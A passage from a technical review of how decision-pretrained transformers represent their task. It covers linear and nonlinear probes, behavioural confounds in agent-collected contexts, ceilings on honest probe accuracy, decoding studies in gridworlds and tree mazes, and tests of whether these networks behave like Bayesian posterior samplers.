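Linear probes can also miss information that is present in the activations. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output head on division modulo 97. The head got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. They argue that a linear output forces a network to represent the information being read out along fixed directions, while a nonlinear output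 allows this but doesn't require it.

If a DPT computes its action scores by applying a linear head to the last layer, those scores must be linearly decodable from that layer. Task identity may be encoded nonlinearly, because the network can compute the action from it in nonlinear steps. If a linear probe fails to decode the goal, it is therefore worth trying a small nonlinear probe, with the same probe trained on the raw inputs and on the untrained network's activations for comparison.

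### When the agent's route reveals the task

Probe results can also mislead when the agent collects its own context. Once an agent in Dark Room has found the goal at (7, 2), it walks there in every episode, so its path shows where the goal is even if all the rewards are deleted from the context. A probe that finds the goal in the activations may therefore be detecting this habitual path, and its success doesn't show that the network worked out the task from the rewards.

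Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, found that trained agents can depend on such habits. They studied agents with a separate encoder, which compresses a context into a vector that the policy receives as its description of the task. In the training data, the contexts for each task came from a policy that had learned that task, so the encoder could tell the tasks apart by behaviour. To test whether it did, they gave the agents contexts collected by policies trained on other tasks, and contexts collected by a random policy. The table shows the average return (closer to zero is better) of a simulated cheetah that must run at a target velocity. FOCAL and Offline PEARL are existing methods, CORRO is Yuan and Lu's own, and the supervised agent received the true task description in training.

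| Method | Contexts like those in training | Contexts from other tasks' policies | Contexts from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | −35.4 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Supervised | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |

The random contexts did little harm, so the encoders cannot have ignored the rewards altogether. PEARL and FOCAL failed when the context showed behaviour suited to a different task. When a cheetah ran at the wrong target speed, the encoders apparently gave its behaviour more weight than the rewards that contradicted it. This evidence comes from returns rather than probe scores, and the agents are not in-context transformers, but the same risk exists wherever behaviour is correlated with task in the training data.

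The problem is still current. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, split the context $X$ into a behaviour part $X_b$, the states and actions, and a task part $X_t$, the rewards and next states. The information that a representation $Z$ carries about the context then splits in two:

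$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z;X_b).$$

The first term on the right is the information $Z$ contains about the environment's responses once the behaviour is known. Their training method tries to increase this term and reduce the other.

The split suggests a check for probing studies, which is to fit the probe on the states and actions alone and measure how well it predicts the task. This check works when only the rewards differ between tasks. When the dynamics differ, each next state is also the starting state of the following transition, so the states contain evidence about the dynamics as well as the policy.

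Fixed contexts avoid most of this confounding. The same policy, with no access to the task, collects the data in every task, and the experimenter draws the query state independently of the goal. Swapped contexts are a sharper test. The experimenter records the route of an agent heading for (7, 2), recomputes the rewards as if the goal were at (2, 8), and gives the result to the network. If the route never crosses (2, 8), an ideal observer can only rule out the visited squares, including (7, 2). If a probe still outputs (7, 2), it is decoding the route rather than the rewards. When the dynamics vary between tasks, the experimenter has to replay the actions in the other environment instead of only recomputing the rewards.

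An AD transformer has probably never been trained on a learning history in which the agent keeps returning to a square that gives no reward, so a strange answer on a swapped context may be due to the unfamiliar input. A reading is more convincing if both fixed and swapped contexts support it.

### How high can an honest score go?

An experimenter who knows the task family can calculate the best possible score in advance. An ideal observer names the task with the highest posterior probability and is right with exactly that probability. No probe can do better on average:

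$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\max_{\tau}\, p(\tau \mid D)\right].$$

In the family of bandits A and B, each pull points to the right bandit with probability 0.8. After three pulls, the observer is right if at least two of them do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

The ceiling on accuracy is 80% after one pull. It is still 80% after two, because the second pull either supports the first guess or cancels out the first pull. It rises to 89.6% after three pulls, stays there after four, and reaches 94.2% after five. A probe that reaches 85% after two pulls is using something other than the evidence from those pulls. With 1,000 test contexts, the standard error near 90% is about one percentage point, so chance could easily explain a score of 91% after three pulls but would be unlikely to explain 95%.

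The usual cause of accuracy above the ceiling is how the contexts were collected. If an expert who knows the bandit pulls the better arm 90% of the time, a single pull identifies the bandit with 90% accuracy even when the reward is hidden. The experimenter should then either recompute the ceiling with those choices as evidence or collect the contexts again with a policy that has no access to the task. The ceiling also depends on the activation's position. Under backward-only attention, the activation at the third pull can contain information about only the first three pulls, however long the context is, so its ceiling is 89.6%.

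Regression scores also have a ceiling. Under squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean of the target, and its expected error is the posterior variance. If half of the Dark Room contexts include the rewarded step and the other half rule out only some squares, a perfect reading of the belief would explain only about half of the variance in the goal's position. Without that calculation, a score of 0.5 could be mistaken for evidence of a mediocre probe or network.

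### Decodable everywhere, transferable almost nowhere

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something with little influence on behaviour. The clearest example from outside reinforcement learning is *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3. Each prompt gave several worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, followed by a new question.

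For 14 simple tasks, the researchers trained linear decoders to identify the task from the activations at each layer and each formatting token (the letters that introduce questions and answers, the colons after them, and the line breaks). They used 100 activations per task and held out a quarter for testing. These tokens are the same in every task, yet the decoders identified the task almost perfectly at all of them once the prompt contained at least one full example.

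Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations could make a model do the task. They took the activation at the last colon before the answer in a prompt with examples, and used it to replace the activation at the same place in a prompt with a question but no examples. For most tasks, this restored much of the accuracy that the examples had provided, and it worked better when the original prompt had more examples. In two counting tasks, even 32 examples restored less than half of the accuracy. Moving activations from the other formatting tokens to the matching tokens left accuracy near zero in most tasks, although the decoders could identify the task there. They describe this persistent signal as inert.

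Decoding accuracy remained high when the researchers repeated the test with nine list-processing tasks that share a vocabulary. They needed this control because a prompt about antonyms contains different words from a prompt about capitals, and attention can carry those words to the formatting tokens, so the decoders might have recognised only vocabulary. They also fitted classifiers on tokens whose activations did not transfer and applied them to the colon whose activation did. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these classifiers identified the list tasks with 74.5% accuracy and all other tasks perfectly, against a chance level of 3% over the whole set. The decodable signal is therefore also present at that colon, and a probe there could pick it up without isolating the part that restores performance.

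"Inert" may be too strong a word. Activations from the colon before a question partly restored some tasks when the researchers wrote them over the colon before the answer, so part of the failure came from where the activations were written. The method also changes only one token at one layer, so it could miss a task spread over many tokens.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026), a small preprint that needs replication, reports that a probe identified the task in Llama 3.2 3B with 100% accuracy at the last token of the examples. Overwriting that token's activation with its counterpart from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Overwriting the activations of all the examples' answer tokens at layer 8 made it switch in 94% of 50 trials for one pair of tasks. The average over all 56 pairs was only 16.7%, and adding a full stop to the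 answers blocked transfer between otherwise identical tasks, so the intervention may have transferred the answer format more than the task.

If patching the query token in Dark Room does not change the agent's route, the experimenter would still have to replace many context tokens together before concluding that the decoded goal has no effect on the route.

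## What do decision-pretrained transformers encode about their task?

The most detailed study of a DPT's internal representations is by Fang and Rajan, who trained decoders on its activations in gridworlds and mazes. Their results are easier to interpret if we know how the model was trained, because training does little to make a network encode a distinction that never affects its predictions.

### What the training labels demand

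Lee and colleagues build each training example by sampling a task, a context of transitions from that task, a query state, and a label, which is an action from the task's optimal policy at the query state. They sample the query state independently of the context, so the network also has to predict actions for states that the agent in the context never visited. In Dark Room, 80 of the 100 squares are goals in training and the other 20 are goals in testing.

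The network $M_\theta$ outputs a probability for each action, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln M_\theta(a^{*} \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j)\right],$$

where $a^{*}$ is the label and $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of the context. The query state comes first and attention runs backwards, so the output at context token $j$ can depend only on the query state and the first $j$ transitions. One pass through the network therefore gives $n$ predictions. The loss counts all of them, including the early ones from before the agent has found the goal. In this arrangement, the most informed prediction is at the last context token, not at the query token.

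Optimal actions are often unavailable, so Lee and colleagues also tried labels from agents that had learned each task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The DPT did about as well as before when the contexts came from those agents' own training, and slightly worse in some settings when the contexts were random.

A single label gives little information about the task. Dark Room has five actions, so a label carries at most 2.3 bits, while identifying one of 80 goals takes 6.3 bits. If the query state is in column 3 and the best move is to the right, the goal could be in any column from 4 to 10. A network that sees the query state first could infer just enough about the goal to predict the label.

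Moving the query state to the end, as Fang and Rajan did, changes this. The network now processes the whole context before it receives the query state, so whatever it computes in the context tokens has to be useful for any query state. In a gridworld, the goal's location is useful for all of them. This arrangement favors representing more of the task in the context tokens, although the network could still do all the necessary computation at the query token.

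The behaviour of DPTs suggests that they learn structure shared across tasks. Lee and colleagues trained one on linear bandits, where a hidden vector $w_\tau$ defines the task and the average reward of arm $a$ is $w_\tau^\top \phi(a)$, with the same features $\phi(a)$ in every task. Pulling one arm therefore gives information about the others. The algorithm that generated the training data ignores this structure, but the DPT did much better than that algorithm and explored almost as efficiently as LinUCB, which is given the features in advance. A learner that kept a separate reward estimate for each arm could not do this. In another test, a version of Dark Room with three possible tasks, the training data contained expert routes for only two of them. The DPT solved the third by joining parts of the two routes in its context.

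These results show that the network uses relations between arms or between states, but not whether it represents $w_\tau$ or a map anywhere in its activations.

### Environments that look different every time

Fang and Rajan trained their three-layer network on each of two families of tasks taken from research on how rodents explore. The first consists of 5 × 5 gridworlds with a reward in one square. The second consists of binary-tree mazes with seven levels and 127 states, 64 of which are dead ends.

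Every state appears as a random vector, and test tasks use vectors that did not appear in training, so the network can infer a state's position only from transitions. Suppose the context contains a move right from $v_1$ to $v_2$ and a move up from $v_2$ to $v_3$. Then $v_3$ is one column to the right of $v_1$ and one row above it, wherever $v_1$ is. To get absolute coordinates, the network also needs to find the edges of the grid. For example, if the walk has covered five columns, the leftmost must be column 1.

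Task identity in the gridworld thus consists of the assignment of vectors to squares and the location of the reward. In Dark Room the agent observes its coordinates, so only the reward's location is hidden.

The contexts come from a fixed exploration procedure, so the agent's route can't reveal the goal if the exploration heuristics don't use the reward.

### From separate transitions to a layout

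If the network pieces the transitions together into a layout, its activations for neighbouring states should become more alike as the context grows. Kernel alignment measures this. The experimenter makes a table $K$ with the similarity between the activations for every pair of states $i$ and $j$, and a second table $G$ with the similarity that the true layout would give them, which falls with distance. In its simplest form, the alignment is

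$$A(K,G) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,G_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}}.$$

Alignment is 1 when the tables are proportional. Fang and Rajan found that alignment with the true layout increased with context length, so the network organises its activations according to the environment while its weights stay fixed.

The increase is more informative than the level. Every state is perfectly similar to itself in both tables, which pushes the score up before the network has learned anything. If similarity in the true layout halves with every step, a network that gave all 25 squares completely unrelated activations would already score 0.67 on the formula above. (Subtracting the averages from both tables first reduces this effect.)

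However, a simple mechanism could increase alignment without the network having anything like a map. The query token could attend to the transitions that start in the current state and copy in the vectors of the states they lead to. The activations of neighbouring states would then contain some of the same vectors and so become similar.

This explanation doesn't account for the second measurement. Fang and Rajan compared the activations for the same location in different environments, such as the top left square in two gridworlds, and found that they became correlated even though the environments had different sensory vectors. Mixing a state's vector with those of its neighbours can't produce this correlation, because the vectors in one environment are unrelated to those in the other. The network must be translating the arbitrary vectors into something closer to a common format, in which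 the top left square has a similar representation whatever its sensory vector.

The correlation between environments also makes it possible for a decoder to read position in an environment it was not fitted on. Because the decoder's weights are fixed, this works only if the network represents position similarly in the new environment and the one used for fitting.

### Position and direction

In the gridworlds, Fang and Rajan decoded the position of a state in the grid. By the second layer, the error on held-out environments was below 1, where 1 is the distance between adjacent squares. Always guessing the centre of the grid would give an average straight-line error of 1.87. The decoder therefore recovered some information about position, but a decoder with an error just under 1 would still often mistake a square for its neighbour.

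Successfully decoding the agent's current position here reveals part of the task's identity, namely which square one vector belongs to. The same vector belongs to different squares in different tasks, and only the context shows which. In most environments, decoding position would reveal nothing about the task.

The held-out gridworld environments were new to the decoders but not to the transformer. Fang and Rajan took 600 tasks from the transformer's training set and used 90% to fit the decoders and 10% to test them. These tasks had only 21 goal locations, or about 29 tasks per location if evenly spread, so the decoders had almost certainly seen every test goal before. In principle, the transformer could have memorised which vectors went with which squares in its training environments. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because alignment grew with context, whereas a memorised position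 would be available from the first observation. Still, testing the same decoders on environments that the transformer had never seen would remove the doubt, as would leaving out some goal locations. For the tree mazes, they used the transformer's test set.

They also decoded the angle from the current state to the goal. No decoder in the study predicted a task label. The task appears instead as relations between the current state, the layout and the goal.

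How much do these relations say about which task it is? If the current position is $p$ and the angle to the goal is $\alpha$, the goal $g$ must lie on a ray:

$$g = p + \lambda\,(\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The distance $\lambda$ is missing. If the agent is in the bottom left corner, at (1, 1), and the angle is 45 degrees, the goal could be at (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) or (5, 5). If the angle is 33.7 degrees, the goal can only be at (4, 3). From a corner, knowing the position and angle perfectly identifies 8 of the 24 possible goals. The same is true from the centre, where the other 16 goals form pairs, with both goals in a pair lying in the same direction.

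The angle to the goal from a second query state in the same task usually resolves the ambiguity. If the goal is at 45 degrees from (1, 1) and straight up from (3, 1), it must be at (3, 3), where the two rays cross. This fails only when both query states and the goal lie on one line.

Noise makes this harder in practice. The directions from the corner to (3, 4) and (4, 5) differ by only 3.2 degrees, and an error of nearly one square in the position moves the whole ray. A more convincing test of whether the activations contain the goal's location would decode its column and row directly and leave some goals out of the decoder's training data.

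The missing distance is unsurprising given the training objective. All goals on one ray from the current state have the same best moves there, so distinguishing them would not improve the DPT's predictions at that state. Similarly, a network that predicts only the best arm could treat two bandits with the same best arm as identical. The DPT may not even need the angle to predict the labels. In an open grid, "up" and "right" are both optimal for every goal above and to the right of the agent. If the labels favor neither move, the network needs to know only whether the goal is above, below or level with the agent, and whether it is to the left, to the right or in the same column.

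A decoder can estimate the angle quite well from that coarse information alone. At the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, a decoder that knew only these two facts could output 45 degrees for every goal up and to the right, and the corresponding diagonal for each of the other quadrants. It would be off by 18.4 degrees for eight of the goals and exactly right for the other sixteen, for an average error of about 6 degrees. Only a smaller error would show that the network encodes a finer direction at the centre. The two accounts are easier to tell apart in the corners, where the agent sees more directions within one quadrant.

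### What the mazes leave in the context tokens

Direction is not very useful in a tree maze, because two branches can be drawn close together but be many moves apart. For tree mazes, Fang and Rajan instead decoded the inverse action and whether a state was on the path to the reward.

Each context token records a move from one state to another, and the inverse action is the move that leads back. In a grid, this is trivial because a move left is always undone by a move right. In a tree where the agent can move up, down to the left or down to the right, the inverse of a move up depends on which branch the agent has just left. The token identifies that branch only by an arbitrary vector, so the network has to infer the inverse action from elsewhere in the context, for instance from an earlier transition where the agent entered the branch from above. A network that can compute inverse actions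 could use the agent's explored routes in reverse.

Path membership is whether a state lies on the path from the root to the reward. A tree has exactly one such path. If the agent is off the path, the best move is always up, because that is the only way out of the wrong branch. If it is on the path, it should take the next step down, or stay if it is at the reward. An agent that knows whether its state is on the path, and which action leads down the path, can therefore choose the best action without searching at decision time.

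The two quantities suggest that the network does some of its planning in advance. Fang and Rajan conclude that it stores intermediate results in the context tokens and retrieves them when it has to act. This is plausible because the path from one dead end to another can take twelve moves, and a query token that looked up one transition per layer could follow only three of them. The context tokens can split up this computation, because each can combine its own transition with earlier ones, and later tokens can build on the result.

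An experimenter who looked only at the query token could therefore underestimate how much task information the network encodes. If the reward is equally likely to be at any of the 64 dead ends, identifying its location takes six bits, one for each choice between left and right. Knowing whether a particular state is on the path to the reward provides at most one bit, for a state just below the root, and about 0.1 bits for a dead end. The full path identifies the reward's location because it ends there, so the tokens could jointly encode the task without any single token containing a task label.

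Accuracy in decoding path membership is informative only if the test examples are balanced or if it is well above the share of the more common answer. A path from the root to a dead end contains only 7 of the 127 states, so a decoder that always predicted "no" would be right for 94% of them.

Tokens from before the first reward provide another check. They can't attend to later tokens, so they cannot contain information about the reward's location. Decoding path membership from them should work no better than guessing based on how often each kind of state lies on the path. If the decoder does better than that, it is picking up something other than the network's inference about the reward. If its accuracy rises only in tokens after the reward, the case for a stored computation is much stronger.

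### Values and blocked attention

Fang and Rajan argue that the network encodes geometry and doesn't act on values. Their argument depends on the finding that their decoders recovered a version of value based on straight-line distance more accurately than true value.

In an open grid, the true value of a state depends on the number of moves to the goal. A state two columns and two rows from the goal is four moves away, as is a state four columns away in the same row. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, both have a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The straight-line distance from the first state to the goal is 2.83 squares, which would give a value of 0.74. A network should therefore treat the two states alike if it tracks true value, but differently if it tracks straight-line distance.

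The two distances are hard to tell apart on a grid as small as 5 × 5, where they correlate at 0.97 over all pairs of squares. A decoder could recover most of one distance from a network that encoded the other, so the difference in accuracy has to come from a small part of the variation. Comparing only pairs of states with the same number of moves to the goal, such as the two above, would isolate the part on which the accounts disagree.

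Fang and Rajan conclude that the network's strategy fits neither model-free learning nor model-based planning. In model-free learning, the network would maintain values and choose the action with the highest one. In model-based planning, it would simulate moves ahead from the current state. The decoding results for value weigh against model-free learning, and the results stored in the context tokens offer an alternative to simulating moves ahead. But a system that prepares parts of a route in advance and looks them up later is still using a model of the environment in the ordinary sense, so their conclusion is best understood as a claim about when the planning takes place.

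The attention experiments come closer to showing that the model uses the information it encodes. In the gridworld, the query token needed its second-layer attention both to tokens near the current state and to tokens near the goal. This fits the decoding results well, because a network that first locates the current vector in the grid and then works out a direction would need transitions around the current state for the first step and around the goal for the second.

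But the network might be using a representation of position stored in those tokens, or only looking up the raw transition to an adjacent square. The effect also needs to be compared with that of blocking the same number of tokens elsewhere, because any gap in the context could disturb the query token.

The arrangement of the input makes a sharper experiment fairly easy. The experimenter could take one exploratory walk that crosses both (2, 4) and (5, 1), and run the network on two versions of it, the first with the reward at (2, 4) and the second with the reward at (5, 1). The two caches would differ only because of the reward. The experimenter would then copy the cached keys and values from the first version into the second for every context token except those that record a visit to either square. The tokens for those visits would still indicate (5, 1), while anything the network had computed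 and stored in the other tokens would indicate (2, 4). If the agent headed for (2, 4), it would be relying on the stored computation. If it headed for (5, 1), the raw transitions would be enough, and the decodable information in the other tokens might have little influence.

### How far the findings extend

All of this evidence comes from small networks and one research group. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) cites Fang and Rajan's study but identifies algorithms from behaviour rather than repeating the probing. No independent replication of the decoders appears to have come out by October 2026.

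Wu and colleagues' behavioural method could still help test the interpretation. They search for histories in which several candidate algorithms would act differently, then measure which candidate's action probabilities are closest to the trained transformer's. If the transformer is within a distance $\epsilon$ of one candidate, and all the candidates are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no other candidate is as close. They stress that this does not identify a unique algorithm inside the network. The method also helps little in an open gridworld, where heading towards the goal and following the true values both lead along a shortest route. A wall between the agent and the goal would make these two strategies choose different actions, but a DPT trained on open grids might respond strangely to the wall for other reasons.

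The closest probing result comes from a transformer that is not a DPT. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* trained a six-layer network on recordings of agents that visited coloured cells of a gridworld in a set order. Linear probe accuracy for the current subgoal jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. There were four possible subgoals, so random guessing would give about 25%. Here too, the information becomes easier to decode after several layers. However, the subgoal changes within a run, so the probe tracks the agent's progress and does not identify a fixed task.

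*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) gives a reason for caution about decoders in general. It studied 15 transformers that predict sequences almost as well as an ideal Bayesian predictor, with an average excess loss of about 0.02 nats per token. Linear probes recovered the exact belief with an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the easiest setting and 0.78 in the hardest. But the trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones, and a baseline that used only the last four tokens did as well or better on another measure, so the probes' success owed little to what the networks had learned.

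Fang and Rajan's design protects against some of this. A fixed decoder cannot translate a new environment's random vector into a position, and an untrained network has no obvious way to do so either. The protection is weaker for the inverse action, which partly follows from the action in the same token. It is also weaker for path membership, because states near the root are much more likely to lie on the path wherever the reward is. An untrained copy of the network would be a useful baseline for both.

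The tasks cover a narrow range. Moves have the same effects in every gridworld, so once the network has matched vectors to squares, it only has to infer the reward's location. Whether the information in the activations amounts to a Bayesian posterior is a separate question, and the behavioural tests by Chen and colleagues are evidence against it.

Newer versions of DPT change what a probe would find. *Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Lisitsa and Peng, 2025) describes a model that receives a learned belief over the rewards along with the context and the query state. Decoding the rewards from this model would show little about what it infers itself, because another network has already done much of the inference. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., 2026) extends decision pretraining to a single model for many domains. Position in a grid and the angle to a goal have no direct counterpart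 in most of these domains, so an experimenter would first have to work out which relations define the task in each one.

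## Is the encoded belief a Bayesian posterior?

Fang and Rajan decoded positions and directions, not probabilities, so their results don't show how a DPT handles uncertainty about its task. Lee and colleagues proved that an ideally trained DPT performs posterior sampling, which is a reason to expect it to handle this uncertainty in a Bayesian way. A posterior sampler draws a task from its posterior and acts for a whole episode as if that task were the true one, then adds the results to its context and draws again. In a bandit, where an episode is a single pull, this method is usually called Thompson sampling.

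### Why an ideal DPT would sample from the posterior

The proof starts from the training loss. When a network can't predict a label with certainty, it minimises cross-entropy by outputting the label's true distribution given the input. A DPT's label is the optimal action in a query state $s$, and it is uncertain because the task is uncertain. The ideal output therefore averages the optimal policies $\pi^*_\tau$ of all the tasks, weighted by the posterior:

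$$M_\theta(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)\, p(\tau \mid D).$$

Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and taking that task's optimal action. This equivalence completes the argument for bandits.

Longer episodes need an extra step. Suppose that an agent in Dark Room has ruled out every square except the two ends of its own row, which are equally likely to be the goal. A posterior sampler picks one end and walks all the way there. An ordinary DPT draws a new action at every step, so at first it wanders left and right at random. For the theorem, Lee and colleagues therefore change the training so that the network also receives some earlier states with the optimal action in each. At test time, it receives the states it has visited in this episode and the actions it took there. The posterior then becomes

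$$p(\tau \mid D, \xi_{h-1}) \propto p(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i=1}^{h-1} \pi^*_\tau(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\xi_{h-1}$ is the record of the episode's first $h-1$ steps. After one step to the left, the goal on the right drops out, because an optimal agent heading there would never have moved left. The network now commits to one end, as a posterior sampler does. The rest of the proof is an induction. If the two agents have behaved alike for $h-1$ steps, they have the same posterior over the sampled task, and so they choose the next action with the same probabilities. The experiments with states used the ordinary DPT, which approximates this version.

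The theorem assumes that the network matches the training distribution exactly, and that this distribution covers every context and state that could arise. It also assumes that the policy that collected the contexts chose actions using only what it had observed so far. If this holds, which policy collected the contexts does not affect the ideal DPT, provided that the policies can produce the same contexts.

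Lee and colleagues violated the last assumption by training a second DPT on contexts in which the best arm was overrepresented. The original DPT behaved like Thompson sampling, but the second behaved more like a cautious rule that prefers arms with a reliable record. This preference made sense because, in the second network's training data, an arm being chosen often was evidence that it was the best one. So a network can differ from Thompson sampling and still be Bayesian about its training data.

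The DPT's Dark Room results also go beyond the theorem, because it reached goals that were held out of training. An exact posterior under the training distribution assigns those goals zero probability, and it is undefined once the agent receives a reward at one of them. If the DPT has a belief over goals, its prior must be broader than the training distribution.

### What approximate training guarantees

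No real network fits its training distribution exactly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, bounded how far an imperfectly trained DPT can be from Thompson sampling. They measured the difference between two action distributions $p$ and $q$ by the Hellinger distance, $D_H(p,q)$, which is the length of the vector $\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}$. With $n$ training sequences of $T$ steps, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

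$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_H(\text{DPT}_t, \text{TS}_t)\right] \le c\,T\sqrt{R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $N$ measures the capacity of the network class, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best network in that class, and $c$ is a constant. More training data shrinks the first term in the brackets, but not the second. For linear bandits, Lin and colleagues proved that some transformer makes $\varepsilon$ small, using a construction whose number of layers grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$.

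The weak point is $R$, which measures how unlikely the collecting policy was to produce the contexts that Thompson sampling would produce. If the collector picks among five arms at random while Thompson sampling has settled on one, each step multiplies $R$ by about 5, or by almost ten million over ten steps. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out this exponential growth in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*. They attribute it to a mismatch between training, where the contexts come from another policy, and deployment, where they result from the network's own choices. To reduce the mismatch, they let the partly trained network generate some of its own training contexts. These contexts made up two thirds of the data in the later phase of their experiments.

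The bound is also an average over the contexts that Thompson sampling would generate. It permits large errors on contexts that almost never occur.

### Reading the posterior from the output

If a DPT were ideal, reading its posterior over best actions would not require a probe, because that posterior would be the network's output. In a bandit, the output probability of an arm would be the posterior probability that this arm is the best. In Dark Room, we could even recover the whole posterior over goals. An optimal agent stays put only on the goal, so

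$$M_\theta(\text{stay} \mid s, D) = p(\text{goal} = s \mid D).$$

An experimenter could keep the context fixed, query the network about each of the 100 squares in turn, and record the probability of staying at each one. If these probabilities are consistent with a single belief, they should sum to 1.

The network could pass this check without holding a posterior over goals in its activations, because it can compute the right probability of staying separately for each query. That probability depends on whether the context contains a reward, whether the agent has visited the query square, and how many possible goals remain. If the agent has found the reward, the probability is 1 on that square and 0 everywhere else. If not, it is 0 on visited squares and 1/n on the others, where n is the number of possible goals remaining.

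In bandits, the output reveals even less about the task, because it merges tasks that have the same best arm.

### Two properties of every posterior sampler

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like posterior samplers, without comparing them to one particular posterior. They derived two properties that every posterior sampler must have under certain assumptions, whatever its prior, and checked whether the networks violated them.

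Sufficient-statistic invariance requires the same action probabilities in any two contexts with the same sufficient statistic, because they contain the same evidence about the task. The order of the pulls, for example, can't matter. In a bandit with normally distributed rewards of known variance, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm matter, so rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 from an arm give the same evidence as three rewards of 0.6.

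The martingale property requires that an agent's action probabilities stay the same on average when it imagines its own future. Take again the two bandits A and B, where arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and suppose that one payout has raised the probability of A to 0.8. The agent should expect the next pull of arm 1 to pay with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A payout would raise the probability of A to 0.941 and a failure would lower it to 0.5, so the average is

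$$0.68 \times 0.941 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.80,$$

exactly where it started. Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 with the probability of A, so its action probability has the same property. If the average moved, the agent could predict how its own opinion would change, and it should have changed its opinion already. The rewards must come from the agent's own predictions for this to hold. With real rewards from bandit A, the average would rise to 0.85, because the agent would be learning.

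### How the tests worked

Chen and colleagues used small transformers with four layers and 32 numbers per position. They trained them separately on three kinds of bandit.

| Bandit | Arms | What varies between tasks | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5 | each arm's mean, uniform from 0 to 1 | normal, standard deviation 0.3 |
| Bernoulli | 5 | each arm's payout probability, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
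| Linear | 10 | a hidden vector of two numbers | normal, standard deviation 0.3 |

The invariance tests used 5,000 sampled tasks with one context each and altered every context without changing its sufficient statistic. One alteration sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest. The other replaced each reward with its arm's average plus random noise that summed to zero within the arm. This second alteration isn't possible when rewards can only be 0 or 1. The tests covered several context lengths, up to 500 pulls in the first two settings and 200 in the linear one. Some contexts came from a fixed policy ("offline") and others from the network's own choices ("online").

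A DPT can't generate its own future rewards, so Chen and colleagues ran the martingale tests on their two variants that predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next pull and its reward in contexts generated by Thompson sampling. For each kind of bandit and deployment mode, they took one starting context and used the variants to generate 5,000 continuations from each starting length.

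The table counts the rejections at the 5% level.

| Network | Invariance tests rejected | Martingale tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not applicable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions are Bernoulli bandits with online starting contexts, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Five more of the fifteen results in that group have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would not be significant after a correction for multiple tests. But every p-value in the group is below $10^{-20}$ when the starting context has 200 pulls or more.

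Chen and colleagues suspected that the networks might simply be sensitive to the order of the pulls. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ for Gaussian bandits without position information, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the final activations. Sorting the pulls now made no difference, as the design guarantees, but every reward-replacement test and every martingale test still rejected the null hypothesis.

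Sensitivity to order is therefore not the whole explanation. But the redesign may have made it harder for the network to estimate the number of pulls. Attention and pooling both compute averages, so without position information the network can estimate that number only from the fixed start token, whose share of the attention shrinks as the context grows. If the estimate is poor, the network's confidence will be wrong even though its output doesn't depend on order.

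### What the rejections establish

The results are strong evidence that these networks are not exact posterior samplers for the bandits on which they were trained. However, the invariance tests assume that each arm's payout stays fixed over time. A network that treated the arms as slowly drifting would rightly give more weight to recent rewards, so it would fail the sorting test even if its inference were exactly Bayesian under that incorrect model. Chen and colleagues state this condition for DPT and argue that the variants meet it by construction because they have Gaussian reward heads. That argument seems insufficient, since the shape of a reward prediction doesn't determine how the network combines past rewards to produce it.

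The altered contexts are also unusual. If pulls arrive in random order, a context of 500 pulls sorted by reward almost never occurs in training. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, almost twice the spread of real rewards. An exact posterior sampler would handle both kinds of context, but an approximate one could be very accurate on ordinary contexts and still fail on these. A gentler test would shuffle ordinary contexts and measure the average magnitude of the change in the output.

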